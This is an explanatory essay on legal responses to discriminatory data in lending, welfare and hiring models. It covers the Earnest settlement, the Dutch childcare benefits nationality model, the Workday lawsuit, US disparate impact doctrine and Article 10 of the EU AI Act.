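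Barocas and Selbst's example of a weak input was the reputation of an applicant's university. Earnest Operations, an American student loan company, used a similar input until September 2017. Its refinancing model included the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of a 2025 settlement, alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. No court has ruled on whether it broke the law.

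Like reputation, the rate is the same for everyone from one college, and it can also be a proxy for race. It may be especially uninformative about people who refinance, because it covers a college's federal borrowers, including those who dropped out, while someone refinancing has often finished the degree and found a job.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff chose the variables and their weights without firm procedures for checking whether they predicted default. Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model, with no written policy on when to do so. The company then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions, so any prejudice in those decisions would have become label bias.

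Applicants would have struggled to discover any of this. Employees who refused a loan had to pick the reasons from a menu that did not always include the college variables, so they sometimes chose another reason. Until June 2023, a separate rule rejected anyone without at least a green card (permanent residence) before the lender assessed their ability to repay.

Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and the settlement gives no figures for the gap between groups or for how well the college rate predicted default. The settlement therefore confirms that a lender used such an input, but not how much harm the input did or whether it predicted default well enough to justify any harm.

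The settlement bans the default rate and college rankings as inputs and requires annual fair lending tests. Earnest must also keep a record of the data it used to train each model, and of every applicant's inputs, score and outcome. With these records, Earnest could compare a model's accuracy across groups, but only for people who got loans. The settlement sets no standard for how well the training data must represent each group.

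The Massachusetts Attorney General relied on a general consumer protection law and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) cites the Attorney General's Office's 2024 advice that existing state laws apply to AI. A state can therefore act against a discriminatory model without first passing a law about algorithms.

### The Netherlands: nationality in childcare benefits

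In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some repay thousands of euros. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined one part of the affair, the use of nationality. Its 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, is based on inspections, interviews and the model's scorecards. The authority needed this evidence because the administration had told it in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019.

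The benefits office had used a risk model since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, then used a few dozen inputs, such as the distance from home to the childcare centre, to score new ones from 0 to 1. Staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them. Selected families might have to send in documents and wait longer for their money.

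One input recorded whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this discriminatory because a more relevant input was available. EU citizens also qualify for the benefit if they have registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners qualify if they are in the country lawfully. The office could have used a single input recording whether the applicant met any of these conditions. If 95 of 100 foreign applicants did, the office's input would raise the scores of all 100, while the better one would raise only the scores of the five who did not. Under European human rights law, the office had to give very weighty reasons for treating people differently by nationality.

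The authority judged relevance by the legal criteria for receiving the benefit. In a model, an input is relevant if it helps predict the label, and here the label was any incorrect application, including one with the wrong number of childcare hours. Nationality could have predicted such mistakes for reasons unrelated to eligibility, such as difficulty with Dutch forms. The office had dropped nationality by October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer added predictive value. An input can therefore improve a model's predictions for years even though it is legally irrelevant.

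The authority's findings are narrower than many accounts of the affair suggest. The model did not use dual nationality, and counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The authority found too little evidence to call the practice racial discrimination. Its reasoning about the model did not depend on error rates or on whether the training examples were representative. If many of those examples came from checks that the model had prompted, it could have had the same feedback loop as Rotterdam's, which a better nationality input would not have fixed.

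Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a tip about fraud in 2014, they requested data on every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and misuse, and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. The authority ruled that this kind of search was discriminatory too.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). According to a government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the office had already stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle complaints, and abandoned it in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection requirements.

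A dispute over the tax administration's other algorithms shows why the wording of an official finding matters. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom writes in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that a news site reported the authority had found more than 50 of these algorithms illegal. The tax administration called that exaggerated, because the authority's letter had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law.

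### Workday: what plaintiffs allege and what a court has decided

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. He alleged that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

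The court's main rulings have been about who may sue and on what grounds, and have not decided whether the software discriminates. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join.

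In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, Hale (2026) reported on a California lawsuit whose plaintiff alleges that Workday's software blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

No one can tell from a hundred rejections alone which data fault, if any, contributed to them. The software might have learned from an employer's past hires, most of them young, it might have relied on career gaps that are weak evidence about older applicants, or it might have had no effect on the decisions. To distinguish between these explanations, the plaintiffs would need the inputs, the labels and the results for other applicants. The agency ruling matters because it keeps in the case the company that holds much of this information.

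### How disparate impact works

Under Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin, a disparate impact case has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that serves the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt. Age claims like Mobley's fall under a different law, which gives employers an easier defence because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

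Courts disagree about how necessary a practice has to be. Barocas and Selbst explain that some ask only for a "manifest relationship" between the test and the job, while others want a significant correlation with important parts of the job. Federal guidelines let an employer validate a test by showing either that its scores predict job performance, or that it measures a trait such as honesty and that the trait matters to the job.

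Statistical significance is a weak requirement when a company has many records. With 1,000 employees, a correlation of about 0.06 between score and performance is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even though the score explains only 0.4 per cent of the variation in performance.

An overall correlation can also hide the fact that an input is useless for a small group. Suppose 950 employees belong to group A and 50 to group B, and the groups have the same average scores and performance. If the correlation is 0.3 in group A and zero in group B, it is 0.285 overall, nearly as high as in group A. Checking group B separately would help, but with 50 people only a correlation of about 0.28 or more would be significant, so even a moderately useful test could fail to reach significance. Under the guidelines, employers should investigate unfairness to a racial, ethnic or sex group, but only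 where that is technically feasible, and it often isn't for a small group.

Barocas and Selbst doubt that plaintiffs could often use the last step of the test, although it seems better suited to bad data because repairing a faulty model is an obvious alternative. Plaintiffs would first have to work out what was wrong with the model. An employer that bought the software may be unable to repair it, so a court would hesitate to say that the employer had refused to. A strict rule of necessity would catch more faulty models, but Barocas and Selbst think it would also nearly end the use of data mining in hiring.

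### The federal retreat and the states

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to give them low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending cases. In November, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

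Disparate impact liability is easier to undo in lending than in employment. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, so a president cannot abolish it by order, and rejected job applicants can still sue. The credit law does not state it as explicitly, and lenders' liability has rested more on regulations and on how courts read the statute.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. California's rules of October 2025 apply its employment discrimination law to automated decision systems, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

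New York City requires employers to have some hiring tools audited every year. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but they do not have to test whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that predicted performance poorly for one group could still pass.

It is uncertain how long the state rules will last. In August, Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that advocates feared new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

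### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

American law mostly judges a practice by its effects. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets welfare benefits. It requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on.

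These words leave much to judgement. "Sufficiently" sets no numerical threshold, and data that matches the population may not be representative enough. In the example based on Rolf and colleagues' formula, the best training set drew a quarter of its records from a group that made up a tenth of the population. It is also unclear from the article whether an input has to be informative within each group or only on average. The article allows errors and gaps that cannot be avoided.

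Article 10 also requires developers to state what the data are supposed to measure, identify gaps, and look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the feedback loop in lending and welfare checks. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A bank could therefore breach the Act by feeding irrelevant or unrepresentative data into a model that its developer had trained well.

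Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, whose use European data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also have to limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex, age and nationality do not count as sensitive data under data protection law, so developers do not need this exception to test for bias based on them.

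Even with this permission, a lender that has never asked customers about their ethnic origin would have to ask them or guess from their names, as the American credit researchers did.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. No court has yet had to decide the minimum number of cases that training data must contain.

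### Data faults that can pass the legal tests

The two approaches cover different faults.

| Fault | American disparate impact law | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input is weak for one group | A model that predicts well overall may pass | Data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned |
| Too few cases from a group | The plaintiff has to find the fault and propose a better practice | Data must be sufficiently representative |
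| Outcomes known only for people approved before | Validation on the employer's own staff can miss it | Developers must identify gaps in the data |
| Biased labels | Validation against the same labels rewards the bias | Developers must state what the data are meant to measure |
| Accurate proxy | May pass if it predicts job performance | Developers must look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination |

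Selective labels are especially hard for an American court to detect. The hypothetical firm that had only ever hired people with a certificate could validate its model on its own staff without discovering that the model misjudged half of group B's applicants, because the people whose performance would reveal the error were never hired. If a court asked whether the certificate was relevant, the truthful answer would be yes, since it does predict performance, although in opposite directions for the two groups.

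Article 10 at least directs attention to such gaps, but a developer could meet its most visible demand, representative data, without correcting false labels. Ceccon and colleagues note that recent laws and standards treat representation as central to preventing discrimination but don't define how much a company must do to find and reduce bias. In their experiments, false labels usually did more harm than a group's small share of the data. For example, if a firm's managers underrate disabled employees, adding reviews of 500 more disabled employees makes the training set more representative, but the added reviews are unfair too.

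### Different causes, different doctrines

The legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe argues that courts and regulators should stop treating "AI bias" as a single problem. His paper, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), separates three causes and matches each to a legal doctrine.

| Cause | Doctrine |
|---|---|
| Someone wrote a discriminatory rule into the code | Disparate treatment |
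| The system absorbed a pattern from skewed training data | Disparate impact |
| Nobody tested a design choice, such as which inputs to use | A duty to investigate, which the law has barely developed |

Eboigbe adds that a defence that works against one kind of claim may be useless or even damaging against another. For example, a company accused of writing a discriminatory rule might reply that the model found the pattern by itself. The company could use this to rebut the charge of intent, but it would then face the question of why nobody had tested the model.

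The allegations against Earnest involve all three causes. The ban on applicants without a green card was a written rule, the use of college default rates was an untested design choice, and the later model copied past decisions. Separating them clarifies what each side has to prove and what the company should fix. In the Dutch case the causes overlap, because officials chose nationality as an input but the model learned from past cases how much weight to give it.

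Even clear categories can group together faults that need different repairs. Skewed training data could mean too few cases, untypical cases or prejudiced labels, and a weakly relevant input falls under design even when nobody had a better one. Applicants also rarely have enough evidence at the start to choose the right category. A duty to investigate would ease that problem, because a plaintiff could show that a company had run no tests and would not first have to explain what went wrong inside the model. Massachusetts made that kind of allegation against Earnest. But the duty's value would depend on which tests it required, and a comparison of selection rates, like New York City's, would miss many of these faults.
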